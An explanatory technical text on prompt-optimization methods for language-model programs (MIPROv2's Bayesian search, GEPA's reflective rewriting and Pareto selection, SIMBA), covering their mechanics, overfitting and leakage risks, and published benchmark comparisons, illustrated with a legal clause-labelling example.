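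The model is the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), a standard tool for tuning the settings of machine learning systems. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023) describes it for functions where lower is better. For a score where higher is better, TPE puts the best-scoring fraction $\gamma$ of the trials so far in a good group and the rest in a bad group. It estimates how often each combination $x$ occurs in the good group, $l(x)$, and in the bad group, $g(x)$, then tries the combination with the highest ratio $l(x)/g(x)$.

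Bayes' rule explains why the ratio is the right thing to maximize. The estimated probability that a trial of $x$ belongs in the good group is

$$P(\text{good} \mid x) = \frac{\gamma\, l(x)}{\gamma\, l(x) + (1-\gamma)\, g(x)}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $g(x)$ shows that this probability depends on $x$ only through $l(x)/g(x)$ and rises with that ratio. The combination with the highest ratio is therefore most likely to score well. The formula does not account for how well it might score, so Watanabe describes TPE as a method that tends to search near combinations that have already succeeded.

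This example uses the two old and two new instructions from the earlier table, ignores the demonstrations, and assumes the optimizer has run ten random trials on 35 clauses each. The best three trials form the good group, and the other seven form the bad group. To avoid zeros, the estimator adds one imaginary trial to each group and spreads it evenly over the four combinations of instructions. The new pair has two good trials and no bad ones, so $l = (2 + 0.25)/4$ and $g = (0 + 0.25)/8$.

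| Restating, labelling | Scores in the ten trials | Good | Bad | $l$ | $g$ | $l/g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, old | 0.69, 0.60, 0.54 | 1 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| New, old | 0.57, 0.51 | 0 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| Old, new | 0.57, 0.54, 0.49 | 0 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| New, new | 0.80, 0.71 | 2 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 18 |

The estimator picks the new pair next, giving it an 89% probability of belonging in the good group, compared with 32% for the old pair. Coordinate ascent could not reach the new pair from the old one. Bayesian search found it because the random trials included it without first requiring either change to help on its own. With four combinations, the random trials were almost certain to include the new pair, but with 10,000, the first trials will miss most of the good combinations.

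The calculation treated each combination as a unit. An older, univariate form of TPE estimates each choice separately and multiplies the results. On the same ten trials, it would give a ratio of 1.3 to the new restating instruction with the old labelling instruction, and 0.4 to the old pair, although the old pair is better. The new restating instruction is credited with successes that depended on the instruction it was paired with. The multivariate form avoids this error, which is why Opsahl-Ong and colleagues chose it. The blog post *dspy optuna prompt optimization* (2026) quotes the line of MIPROv2's code that turns on the multivariate form. That line also sets a random seed and keeps the other defaults of Optuna, the library that supplies the estimator.

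Those defaults matter in short runs. Optuna chooses combinations at random until ten trials have finished. It then puts the top 10% of trials, rounded up, in the good group, up to a maximum of 25, so after ten trials the group contains one. In the example this would be the new pair's 0.80, and the new pair would still have the highest ratio, at 5. But suppose the new pair had scored 0.71 both times and the old pair had scored 0.74 on one easy batch. The old pair would then be the only good trial, with a ratio of 2.8, and the new pair's ratio would fall to 0.6. The estimator would favor the old pair until enough of its ordinary scores had accumulated in the bad group to lower its ratio, which can take up much of a run of 20 or 30 trials.

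The estimator also has no information about the prompts' wording. For a choice with $C$ options, the usual formula gives weight $1-b$ to an option that matches an earlier trial and $b/(C-1)$ to every other option, where $b$ controls the smoothing. If instruction 7 differs from instruction 3 by one word, a good result for instruction 3 raises the estimate for instruction 7 no more than for an unrelated instruction. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also note as a shortcoming that past results guide the choice among existing proposals but cannot improve those proposals.

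### Minibatches and full evaluations

MIPRO saves rollouts by scoring most trials on a random sample of the examples, called a minibatch. The default minibatch size in MIPROv2 is 35 examples. After every five trials, the optimizer takes the combination with the best average so far and scores it on the full validation set. When the trials run out, it returns the combination with the best score on the full set.

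With 100 validation clauses and 30 trials, the minibatches take $30 \times 35 = 1{,}050$ rollouts and six full evaluations take another 600. Scoring all 30 trials in full would take 3,000. Bootstrapping the demonstrations takes additional rollouts in either case.

Scoring on fewer examples makes the scores noisier. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) gives a standard deviation of about 0.48 per example on one hard benchmark, so a score on 10 examples has a standard error near 0.15. With the same standard deviation, the formula $\sigma/\sqrt{s}$ for $s$ examples gives a standard error of 0.08 for a minibatch of 35 and 0.05 for all 100 clauses. Two combinations that differ by 5 points would often swap ranks from one minibatch to the next.

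The paper's own optimizer, BudgetAPO, chooses its sample size by first scoring the seed prompt on 16 examples and calculating the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores. It then sets the sample size to $s = (\sigma/\tau)^2$, where $\tau$ is the standard error the user will accept. For $\sigma = 0.48$ and $\tau = 0.05$, $s$ is about 92 examples. On a task with less variation, the sample can be much smaller, which leaves more of the budget for new candidates. BudgetAPO scores competing prompts on the same examples so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out, which added 1.4 points in the paper's tests. MIPRO draws a new random minibatch for each trial, so it loses this advantage but avoids tuning every decision to one small sample.

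Full evaluation corrects much of the minibatch noise. If a poor combination gets an easy minibatch, its score will usually fall when it is evaluated on all 100 clauses. But a good combination that gets a hard minibatch may never reach a full evaluation, and the estimator may not try it again.

The final choice can still overfit the validation set, because the optimizer compares several full scores on the same clauses and returns the highest. Very small sets make this worse. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 validation examples, the gains in MIPROv2's validation scores were up to 7 points too high.

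If a clause appears in the prompt as a demonstration and is also used for scoring, the model can copy the answer. The original MIPRO took its demonstrations from the training set and scored its candidates on the same set. MIPROv2 accepts a separate validation set and selects one automatically if the user doesn't supply it. DSPy's *MIPROv2 Optimizer*, an older page marked as outdated, says that 80% of the training examples are then used for validation. The department can avoid this overlap by passing its 100 training and 100 validation clauses separately.

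### The MIPRO benchmark

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested these methods in 2024 on seven tasks, running each method five times per task. The task model was Llama-3-8B, which is small and old by current standards, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the instructions. The paper's ranking of the methods is now mainly of historical interest, but the paper is still useful because it tested instructions and demonstrations separately and reported training and test scores side by side.

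HotPotQA consists of questions whose answers require two Wikipedia articles. HotPotQA Conditional adds formatting rules that depend on the type of answer. In HoVer, the program must find the documents needed to check a claim, and ScoNe consists of logic puzzles with nested negation. Iris and Heart Disease are classic classification datasets built from measurements. The seventh task, Iris-Typo, came from an accidental misspelling of a species name in the prompt, which the team kept to test whether an optimizer could recover from a faulty seed. Most tasks had 500 training examples, but Heart Disease had 120 and Iris had 75.

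The table gives average test scores. The instruction-only scores are from the best of the methods tested on each task. The demonstration-only scores are from bootstrapping with random search, which generates many demonstration sets, scores each and keeps the best. MIPRO optimized both instructions and demonstrations.

| Task | Seed prompt | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both (MIPRO) |
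|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe | 69.1 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| HotPotQA | 36.1 | 39.3 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HoVer | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| HotPotQA Conditional | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Iris | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris-Typo | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart Disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Demonstrations usually helped more than instructions. The paper counts HotPotQA Conditional as the only exception, though the best instruction-only method also had a slightly higher average on ScoNe. The differences were very large on Iris and Heart Disease. Format may be part of the reason, because Heart Disease is a yes-or-no question and the seed prompt's 26.8% is far worse than guessing. The paper argues that good demonstrations teach more than format, since different sets of them led to very different scores, and both explanations could apply to the same task.

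Demonstrations can't easily convey conditional rules like those in HotPotQA Conditional, where the model had to give people's names in lower case, leave punctuation out of place names, end dates with "Peace!" and write everything else in capitals. A few examples may not cover every case, and even if they do, the model has to infer what distinguishes the cases. An instruction can state the rules directly. Instruction-only search therefore beat demonstrations by about 4 points, and MIPRO beat both by a wide margin. However, the starting prompt already contained the rules, so the optimizers only improved how well the model followed them. The paper says that its methods have limited ability to infer such rules without a handwritten seed. If the legal department has a convention for clauses that fit two types, it should write that convention into the seed prompt.

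MIPRO had the highest average on five of the seven tasks, though its 0.2-point lead over the best demonstration-only method on HotPotQA was not statistically significant. It is also unclear how much the estimator contributed. Bayesian search over demonstration sets scored higher than random search on all three tasks where the paper compared them (77.4 against 75.4 on ScoNe, 46.2 against 45.8 on HotPotQA and 37.6 against 37.2 on HoVer), but only the ScoNe difference was significant. Including both instructions and demonstrations in the search seems to have mattered more than the search method.

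### Training and test scores on Iris

The Iris task is to identify the species of a flower from four measurements, and a few simple rules nearly solve it. MIPRO reached 98.4% on the training flowers and 88.6% on the test flowers. Random search over demonstrations reached 95.2% and 94.1%. Someone who compared only the training scores would have chosen MIPRO, which scored 5.5 points lower on the test flowers.

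With 75 flowers in each set, MIPRO led by an average of two or three flowers in training and trailed by about four on the test. One likely cause is that MIPRO had more prompts to choose from. It could combine 30 instructions with 30 demonstration sets to make 900 possible prompts, while random search considered about 30. A larger pool contains more prompts that happen to suit the 75 training flowers, and MIPRO did not penalize them because it scored candidates on the same flowers that supplied the demonstrations.

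A large pool and a small training set do not always produce such a gap. MIPRO scored 69.1% in training and 68.7% on the test for Iris-Typo, and 75.2% in training and 74.2% on the test for Heart Disease, which had 120 training patients. The Iris result shows that Bayesian search can overfit badly enough to reverse a comparison, but one task with 75 test flowers is weak evidence of how often this happens.

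The benchmark also gives only mixed support to a rule of thumb in DSPy's selection guide, that tuned demonstrations tend to overfit while tuned instructions tend to generalize. On HotPotQA, which had 2,000 test questions, MIPRO restricted to instructions gained 4.8 points over the seed prompt in training but only 0.7 on the test. Random search over demonstrations gained 13.2 points in training and 9.7 on the test. On HoVer, the full training gains of both methods carried over to the test. DSPy's overview of optimizers recommends MIPROv2 for longer runs of 40 trials or more, with at least 200 examples to prevent overfitting. The legal department's 100 training and 100 validation clauses only just meet that minimum.

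## Rewriting prompts from execution traces

COPRO and MIPROv2 learn only from scores, which don't show why a clause failed. Reflective optimizers give the proposer model the execution trace, a record of what each module received and produced, and ask it for a better instruction. The best known is GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025.

Suppose a clause allows the customer to end the contract if the supplier does not fix a breach within 30 days. The first module restates this as "The supplier has 30 days to fix problems", and the second labels it "service levels". The score is 0, but the trace includes the restatement, which omits the right to end the contract. A reflection model given the trace can rewrite the first module's prompt to require that restatements keep any such right.

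### The GEPA loop

GEPA needs a program with a seed prompt, a metric, a budget and two sets of examples. The reflection model may read examples from the feedback set. The selection set only supplies scores. In DSPy these are the training and validation sets, so the legal department would use 100 clauses for each. GEPA scores the seed on the selection set and then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the pool of candidates and one of the parent's modules to rewrite. By default, the modules take turns.
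2. It runs the parent on a minibatch from the feedback set, normally three examples, and records the traces.
3. It calls the metric, which returns a score and feedback text for each run.
4. The reflection model reads the module's current instruction, its part of the traces, the scores and the feedback, and writes a new instruction.
5. GEPA runs the rewritten program on the same three examples. If the average score does not rise, it discards the rewrite.
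6. If the score rises, the new candidate joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

For the legal department, a rejected rewrite uses six rollouts and an accepted one uses 106. Most of the budget therefore goes to measuring candidates. In one of the paper's runs on HotPotQA with the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA used about 6,900 rollouts but called the reflection model only 64 times. At six rollouts per rewrite, the minibatches account for fewer than 400. The rest would be enough for about 21 passes through the 300 selection examples.

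Three examples make a weak test. If every clause had a 70% chance of passing on each run, a rewrite that made no difference would still score higher than its parent about 33% of the time. The real rate is probably lower, because a program tends to give the same answer to the same clause twice. Still, the minibatch is mostly useful for rejecting bad rewrites with few runs, and the selection set is needed to measure the remaining ones accurately.

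Accepted rewrites build on one another. The paper includes a series of prompts from PUPA, a task in which a trusted model must reword a user's request so that an outside model can help without learning private details. The seed, a short instruction, scored 82.26. The first rewrite in the series was about a page long and scored 90.99, and the next two scored 94.44 and 94.67.

### Pareto selection

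A search that always picks the candidate with the highest average as the parent can use its whole budget on one prompt that is hard to improve. GEPA also keeps candidates that do well on particular examples. In this invented case, three candidates have each run on four selection clauses, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

| Candidate | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 | Average | Chance of becoming the parent |
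|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 75% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 25% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |

GEPA first lists the candidates with the best score on each clause. These are A and C on clauses 1 and 2, A on clause 3, and B on clause 4. It then removes dominated candidates. One candidate dominates another if it scores at least as well on every clause and better on at least one. GEPA removes C because A ties with it on clauses 1, 2 and 4 and scores higher on clause 3. It keeps B because only B passes clause 4.

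GEPA samples the remaining candidates in proportion to the number of clauses on which they have the best score, including ties. A has three and B has one, so

$$P(A) = \frac{3}{3+1} = 0.75, \qquad P(B) = \frac{1}{3+1} = 0.25$$

C has no chance of being chosen as the parent, although its average is twice B's, because A passes everything that C passes. B may contain a useful rule that A lacks. Without the removal step, C would have been the parent a third of the time. *AdaGEPA* (2026) points out that this pruning affects only the choice of parent, and C stays in the pool.

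If all the candidates failed a fifth clause, they would all tie for the best score of 0. The weights of A and B would each rise by one, and their chances of selection would become 67% and 33%. So with a pass/fail metric, a candidate's weight is the number of clauses it passes plus the number that no candidate passes. Two surviving candidates that pass 70 and 60 clauses out of 100 have similar chances of selection, and a single lucky pass on a hard clause can keep the weaker one from being removed.

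GEPA's logs include two scores that are easy to confuse. According to GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the frontier score is the score from choosing the best prompt separately for each example. In the table, the frontier score is 100% because at least one of prompts A and B passes each clause. But the department can deploy only one prompt, and the best single prompt scores 75%.

### Merging

Different branches of the search may improve different modules. If one candidate has a better restating instruction and another has a better labelling instruction, GEPA can merge them into a program with both.

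The two candidates must be on the Pareto front (the set that survives the removal step) and share an ancestor that scores no higher than either of them. There must also be at least one module that only one of them has changed. The merged program takes the changed version of each such module. If both have changed a module, it takes the higher-scoring candidate's version. DSPy allows up to five merges per run by default.

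Merging does not solve the earlier example where coordinate ascent got stuck. Each new instruction lowered the pass rate on its own, but the two together raised it. GEPA would not merge the two candidates because both score below their shared ancestor. A DSPy setting that rewrites all modules in the same step is more likely to find the pair.

The evidence for merging is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues tested it on four tasks with multi-module programs. Merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's test score on every task except HotPotQA, where it lowered the score, while Qwen3 8B showed the opposite pattern. They attribute the difference to the timing of the merges, since both models used the same settings. But one would also expect four gains and four losses if merging made no difference on average.

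### The selection ablation

The paper tested Pareto selection by changing only GEPA's rule for choosing which candidate to rewrite, with Qwen3 8B as the task model. The alternatives were greedy selection, which always rewrites the candidate with the highest average score, and beam search, which works from the top four. IFBench tests whether a model obeys constraints on its output, such as mentioning a word at least three times. All scores are on test examples.

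| Rule for choosing a parent | HotPotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed prompt) | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | |
| Greedy | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 6.05 |
| Beam search | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 5.11 |
| Pareto | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 12.44 |

Pareto selection did best on every task, and its average gain was about twice that of either alternative. This is good evidence that it helped the search with this model. The paper says greedy selection did worse because it found one improvement and then used up its budget on failed attempts to refine it.

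That is a claim about exploration, and the ablation gives little information about overfitting. The paper does not print selection-set scores beside these test scores, so a reader can't calculate the generalization gap for each rule. Pareto selection may have found prompts that were better on both sets, with the same gap or a larger one. Pareto selection also affects only the choice of parent. GEPA still returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set, so a candidate can win because of a lucky score.

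On IFBench, greedy selection returned a prompt that scored 6.5 points below the seed on the test. The seed was in the pool throughout, so that prompt must have scored at least as well as the seed on the selection set. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) states the assumption that failed here, that improvements on the selection data are informative about unseen examples. One likely reason is that the IFBench test uses kinds of constraint that are not in the training or selection data.

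Pareto selection avoided this loss in the ablation but does not reliably prevent it. GEPA with merging also used Pareto selection, but its IFBench prompt scored 28.23, 8.7 points below the seed.

### What the trace adds to the score

Feedback text can give the proposer model facts it would not otherwise have, whereas a score of 0 shows only that something went wrong. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to help GPT-4o write code for a new AMD chip. When a program failed to compile, the feedback function used the error message to find relevant passages in the technical manuals. With neither GEPA nor the manuals, the code's average vector utilization, a measure of how fully it uses the chip, was 4.25%. It was 16.33% when the coding agent received passages from the manuals directly, and 26.85% with a single prompt from GEPA and no access to the manuals at run time. However, GEPA tuned and scored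 that prompt on the same tasks, so the figure does not show how well the prompt would work on new ones.

People can write the feedback too. The department could store a lawyer's explanation with each label, such as "this is a termination clause because the 30 days only delay the customer's right to leave". GEPA's FAQ recommends this and advises users to include as much detail as possible, including reference solutions.

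The trace helps identify which module caused a failure, but GEPA's default schedule updates the modules in turn regardless of the cause. If the restatement is at fault on the labelling module's turn, the reflection model can only adapt the labelling instruction to bad input. DSPy lets the metric return separate feedback for each module, which can reduce this problem.

In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) tested how much the examples themselves help by varying what the reflection model could read. They used a search modeled on GEPA, with Qwen3.5-9B as both task model and reflection model, on five datasets. In one version, the reflection model read three failed examples at a time. In another, it read only the task description and the current instruction, though the search still tested its rewrites on three examples.

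With failure examples, test scores rose by an average of 8.0 points, compared with 4.5 without them. The whole advantage came from one set of mathematics problems, where the version with failure examples improved from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four datasets, that version gained an average of 1.5 points, while the version without them gained 2.5. Each result comes from one search, so small differences mean little.

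These results are a reason to doubt that reading failures always helps, but they don't test it under the conditions where it should help most. Every program had only one prompt, so the optimizer never had to work out which module caused a failure. The reflection model was also small, and GEPA's developers recommend a frontier model for that role.

### SIMBA

SIMBA (Stochastic Introspective Mini-Batch Ascent), another optimizer in DSPy, learns from differences between runs of the same example. According to DSPy's documentation and source code, it draws 32 training examples and runs each one six times, using various candidates from its pool. It then ranks the examples by the difference between their best and worst scores.

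SIMBA puts a clause that sometimes passes and sometimes fails at the top of the list, because comparing its runs may reveal what made the difference. For each of the top examples, it copies a candidate and either adds a successful run as a demonstration or has a language model write a rule based on the runs. It makes up to seven new candidates this way and scores them on the same 32 examples. After eight rounds, it scores the seed and up to six of the round winners on the full training set and returns the best. With 100 training clauses, the whole process takes about 4,000 rollouts.

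SIMBA gives a low rank to a clause that fails every time, because its best and worst scores are the same. GEPA can still learn from such a clause if the feedback explains the failure. SIMBA also takes no separate validation set. Its log labels the final comparison "VALIDATION", but that comparison uses the training examples, some of which may already be in the prompt as demonstrations.

### How training content gets into the prompt

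A reflection model that reads training examples can copy them into the instruction it writes. In GEPA, the model sees the inputs, and the feedback often contains the correct answers. The reflection prompt in Appendix C of the paper tells the model to look for all "niche and domain specific factual information" in the examples and include it in the new instruction, because the assistant may not have that information later. The prompt also asks for any generalizable strategy the assistant used, but it doesn't tell the model to leave out facts that apply only to the examples.

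It is often right to record specific facts in the prompt. If the department treats every clause about returning documents as a confidentiality clause, the prompt should state this convention because the task model can't infer it. The label of one supplier's clause 14.2 is also a specific fact, but it is useless for labeling any other clause. The rewriting request does not distinguish between these two kinds of fact.

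A rewrite that copies answers from the examples the reflection model has just read will probably pass the acceptance test, because GEPA tests it on the same three examples. The copied answers don't improve the score on a separate selection set, but they may not lower it either, so they can remain in a prompt that also contains a useful rule. If the user provides no validation set, DSPy also uses the training set for selection and logs a warning that GEPA will overfit its prompts to that set.

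Some final prompts contain copied content. The HotPotQA prompt that GEPA produced for GPT-4.1 Mini includes three complete questions with their answers, one about a racing driver's nickname. They illustrate a rule about giving short answers, so they may help as informal demonstrations. One of the PUPA prompts gives a person's full name, apparently from a user's query, as an example of the private details to remove. Only the trusted model receives this prompt, but anyone who publishes or shares it also discloses the name.

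According to GEPA's FAQ, example content in early prompts is normal, and later rounds turn it into general rules. The HotPotQA prompt shows that this doesn't always happen. At Dropbox, Wang and Meyerzon found that their optimizer copied keywords, usernames and phrases from documents into the prompt of their relevance judge and changed the judge's rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4. They added a warning to the feedback text telling the reflection model not to include examples or keywords from the examples. DSPy users can also replace the rewriting request by supplying a custom instruction proposer.

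Banning all domain facts would probably go too far. Zhou and Cheng compared a reflection prompt that asked for facts and formulas from the examples with one that prohibited them. Asking for them raised test accuracy by 6.2 points on HotPotQA but lowered it slightly on three of the other four datasets, for an average gain of 0.9 points. The validation gain exceeded the test gain by 2.7 points with facts and 2.5 without, so recording facts in general did not appear to cause much more overfitting.

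Copying can also increase without any instruction to copy. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a different optimizer, which searches for guidelines that a second model follows when it writes prompts. None of the guidelines told that model to reveal the answer, but some led it to do so. The resulting prompts scored well, so the search favored those guidelines. The paper's filter against this rejects prompts that contain typical answer phrases, but it catches only obvious leaks.

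*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), which measured copied answers in a research agent's prompt, predicts more memorization in domains with recurring names and fixed document templates. Supplier contracts have both, so copying is a particular risk for the legal department. If the same supplier's standard clauses appear in all three sets, a rule that mentions the supplier by name could raise even the test score and then fail on a new supplier. The department should put all of a supplier's contracts in the same set.

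## Which optimizer performs better, and how stable the answer is

Published comparisons of these optimizers disagree. Much of the disagreement comes from test conditions such as the quality of the seed prompt, the number of calls allowed and the number of repeated runs. GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every task in a benchmark run by GEPA's developers, but in another paper, with a limit of 250 calls, GEPA usually returned the seed prompt unchanged.

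### GEPA's benchmark

Agrawal and colleagues compared optimizers on six tasks, using two task models. Two of the tasks, AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math, consist of mathematics problems, and the other four are the ones from the selection ablation. All scores are on test examples.

| Task model | Task | Seed prompt | MIPROv2, instructions only | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | HotpotQA | 38.00 | 38.00 | 58.00 | 69.00 |
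| GPT-4.1 Mini | IFBench | 47.79 | 52.04 | 49.15 | 52.72 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | HoVer | 46.33 | 51.33 | 48.33 | 51.67 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | PUPA | 78.57 | 91.85 | 83.37 | 94.47 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | AIME-2025 | 49.33 | 48.67 | 51.33 | 59.33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 60.97 | 61.84 | 64.13 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Average | 53.03 | 57.14 | 58.67 | 65.22 |
| Qwen3 8B | HotpotQA | 42.33 | – | 55.33 | 62.33 |
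| Qwen3 8B | IFBench | 36.90 | – | 36.22 | 38.61 |
| Qwen3 8B | HoVer | 35.33 | – | 47.33 | 52.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | PUPA | 80.82 | – | 81.55 | 91.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | AIME-2025 | 27.33 | – | 20.00 | 32.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | – | 46.60 | 51.95 |
| Qwen3 8B | Average | 45.23 | – | 47.84 | 54.85 |

On GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA improved on the seed prompts by an average of 12.19 points and MIPROv2 by 5.64. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained 9.62 points and MIPROv2 gained 2.61. GEPA scored higher than MIPROv2 in all 12 combinations of task and model.

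The results don't show that reflective optimizers are better in general. In TextGrad and Trace, two earlier methods, a language model also reads what went wrong and proposes changes. On GPT-4.1 Mini, TextGrad gained 6.11 points, about the same as MIPROv2, and Trace gained only 3.27.

Demonstrations had mixed effects. On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, MIPROv2 gained nothing when it changed only the instructions, but gained 20 points when it could also add demonstrations. On PUPA, the instruction-only version scored 8.5 points higher than the version that could use both.

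With Qwen3 8B, MIPROv2's score on AIME-2025 fell from 27.33 to 20.00, but this is weak evidence that MIPROv2 harms mathematical reasoning. AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, and all the AIME scores are multiples of 1/150, which suggests five attempts at each problem. If so, the fall is 11 answers out of 150. Even if all 150 answers were independent, each score would have a standard error of more than 3 points, and repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent. With GPT-4.1 Mini, MIPROv2 raised the AIME score by 2 points.

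### How much two runs differ

The benchmark tables give one score per combination and don't show how much it would vary if the search were run again. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) ran GEPA three times per task without merging. On HotpotQA, the mean was 58.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini and 51.9 with Qwen3 8B, with a standard deviation of 4.0 in both cases. Both means are more than 10 points below the scores Agrawal and colleagues published. *FAPO* (2026) also reran GEPA and got scores ranging from 3.78 points below to 7.97 points above the published ones. Differences in setup probably explain part of this, so a GEPA score from one paper should not be compared with a MIPROv2 score from another.

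If every optimizer's score on every task had a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, the difference between two optimizers' single-run scores on a task would have a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$ points. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA's leads over MIPROv2 on IFBench, HoVer and LiveBench-Math are all under 4 points, so another pair of runs could easily reverse any of them. Averaging the difference over six tasks would reduce its standard deviation to about 2.3 points. GEPA's average lead was 6.6 points, so it would be much more secure than the lead on any one task.

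*SEPO* (2026) found such reversals when it compared its own optimizer, SEPO, with GEPA on tasks with high variance between runs. In three extra pairs of runs on a logical deduction task, SEPO scored 49.5, 44.0 and 46.5, and GEPA scored 45.5, 51.0 and 41.5. A comparison based only on the second pair would have favored GEPA by seven points, but over all six pairs the means were 47.0 for SEPO and 46.5 for GEPA.

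Papers in this literature commonly run each method three times, which is too few to settle small differences. With a standard deviation of 4 points across runs, the difference between two three-run means has a standard error of 3.3 points. Reducing that error to 1.5 points would take about 14 runs of each optimizer.

### A weak seed favors reflection

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services compared all three families in *ESPO*, the paper that introduced their own optimizer of the same name. ESPO sorts all the training errors into patterns before it rewrites the prompt. The searches started from deliberately bad seed prompts, such as "Refuse to answer" for PUPA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the task model, and each task had 70 training, 30 validation and 500 test examples. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of three searches.

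| Task | Seed prompt | COPRO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet (sentiment) | 37.57 | 66.55 ± 1.80 | 74.62 ± 1.50 | 68.72 ± 2.20 | 74.79 ± 1.18 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 23.05 | 89.34 ± 1.20 | 86.65 ± 1.40 | 89.22 ± 1.50 | 94.28 ± 0.84 |
| PUPA | 1.58 | 54.21 ± 2.00 | 1.72 ± 0.12 | 58.57 ± 2.30 | 59.86 ± 1.60 |
| GSM8K | 32.51 | 36.68 ± 1.00 | 37.37 ± 1.00 | 96.57 ± 0.50 | 96.65 ± 0.40 |
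| HotpotQA | 25.60 | 14.33 ± 0.90 | 14.23 ± 0.90 | 43.98 ± 1.80 | 44.77 ± 1.40 |
| ScoNe | 48.95 | 45.99 ± 1.50 | 46.58 ± 1.50 | 84.52 ± 2.00 | 89.10 ± 1.20 |
| HoVer | 47.88 | 48.15 ± 1.60 | 47.81 ± 1.60 | 53.60 ± 2.40 | 62.40 ± 1.50 |
| Average | 31.02 | 50.75 | 44.14 | 70.74 | 74.55 |

GEPA's average is 20 points above COPRO's and 27 above MIPROv2's, but its real advantage is probably smaller. On GSM8K, HotpotQA, ScoNe and HoVer, where the program reasoned step by step before answering, the prompts from COPRO and MIPROv2 were exactly as long as the prompt from plain bootstrapping, which doesn't rewrite instructions, and scored about the same. The lengths also matched for the other four task models that Liu and colleagues tried, so the search apparently left the instruction unchanged in all 40 combinations of five models, four tasks and two optimizers. It seems more likely that the experiment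 connected these optimizers to step-by-step programs incorrectly than that all 40 searches failed to find a better instruction.

On the three tasks where the program answered directly, COPRO averaged 70.0 and GEPA averaged 72.2. MIPROv2 averaged 54.3 because it failed completely on PUPA. MIPROv2 builds demonstrations from successful runs, and a program instructed to refuse produces almost none.

Liu and colleagues then ran each method once from a competent seed prompt, which defined the task and output format and warned of one or two known pitfalls. GEPA averaged 71.1 over all seven tasks, barely above its average from the bad seeds, and its lead over MIPROv2 shrank to 5.9 points. On the three direct-answer tasks the order reversed, with COPRO at 72.5, MIPROv2 at 71.1 and GEPA at 70.3. GEPA trailed COPRO there only because of PUPA, where it stayed at the seed's score of 48.2. It had reached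 58.6 on PUPA from the seed "Refuse to answer", so the better seed led to a worse final prompt.

An optimizer may add little when the seed is already good. In *MAGE* (2026), a program that already reasoned step by step scored 71.1% before optimization with MIPROv2 and 68.9% after.

### A small budget favors cheaper searches

In the benchmark by Agrawal and colleagues, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task with Qwen3 8B. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* allowed each optimizer only 250 calls to the task model. The paper tested its own optimizer, BudgetAPO, against five others on seven benchmarks with five task models, giving 35 combinations. Each method ran three times per combination, always starting from the seed prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The table shows averages over the seven benchmarks.

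| Task model | Seed prompt | OPRO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | BudgetAPO | GEPA runs that returned the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 65.56 | 67.58 | 66.62 | 67.11 | 71.57 | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.80 | 63.22 | 63.80 | 60.10 | 65.24 | 81% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 64.28 | 65.78 | 66.16 | 66.11 | 67.40 | 90% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 58.11 | 60.43 | 58.80 | 58.51 | 61.43 | 90% |
| Ministral-8B | 48.15 | 50.72 | 49.76 | 47.83 | 51.98 | 95% |

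MIPROv2 averaged 61.0 over the five models and GEPA averaged 59.9, the reverse of their order in GEPA's own benchmark. GEPA scored lower because it first tests the seed prompt on the whole selection set, which had 300 examples on five of the seven benchmarks, so the budget ran out before the search had properly started.

GEPA's mean score was below the seed's in 11 of the 35 combinations. In these cases GEPA had usually returned the seed unchanged, so most of the differences must come from scoring the same prompt twice. The same noise can also look like an improvement. With Gemma on HotpotQA, GEPA returned the seed in all three runs, yet its mean was 54.3 and the seed's recorded score was 50.6. The scores could differ because the seed's came from a single run, the HotpotQA test questions changed from run to run, and the task model sampled its answers at random.

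GEPA did not always produce a new prompt, but only one of the 15 it did produce scored more than a point below the seed. MIPROv2 produced a new prompt every time, and 27% of its prompts scored more than a point below the seed.

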